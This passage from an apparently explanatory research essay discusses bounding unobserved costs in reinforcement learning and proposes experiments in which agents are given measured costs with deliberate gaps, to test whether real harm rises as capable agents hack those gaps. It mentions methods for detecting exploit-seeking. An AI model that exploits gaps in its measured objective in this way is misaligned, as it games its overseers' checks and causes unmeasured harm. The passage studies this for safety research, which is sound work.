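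UK AISI asks when a learner can identify a true reward that depends on things it never observes directly, such as suffering, and how many samples that takes. Where exact identification is impossible, it asks for upper and lower limits on the reward that are tight enough to rule out catastrophic actions. If cost is defined as negative reward, the lower limit again gives an estimate that never falls below the actual cost. UK AISI's agenda also includes finding regret bounds that hold when the environment contains traps and the learner's assumptions about it are wrong.

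### How to settle the dispute

A theorem could settle part of the question if it showed that a learner with function approximation can find such an upper limit on cost from a number of labels that grows with the number of features, not the number of states. The limit would also have to leave some useful policies within the budget, since a learner could trivially meet the first requirement by classing every policy as dangerous. An impossibility result would be just as informative, particularly if it held when people can judge short pieces of behaviour but not their long-term effects.

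Researchers could test whether actual harm rises as agents improve while the measured cost stays within its budget. They could build environments in which they know the actual cost, give the agents a measured cost with deliberate gaps, and train agents of increasing ability under the same budget. They could repeat the experiment with each of the four replies and with more state variables. If actual harm levelled off under one of these replies, even for the strongest agents, the sceptics' argument would be much weaker. A sudden rise in harm at some level of ability, as in the traffic task, would support their argument.

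Such tests need a reliable way to recognise hacking. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) describes current methods as underdeveloped and often reliant on language models to judge an agent's reasoning afterwards. With deliberate gaps, a program could instead check whether the agent used one. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends also closing the gap and observing whether the behaviour persists, which would help distinguish an agent that looks for exploits from one that happened to find an easy exploit.

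Like other tests, these experiments would provide little evidence about rare catastrophes, because ruling out a failure rate of one in a million with 95% confidence would take about three million independent trials without a failure.
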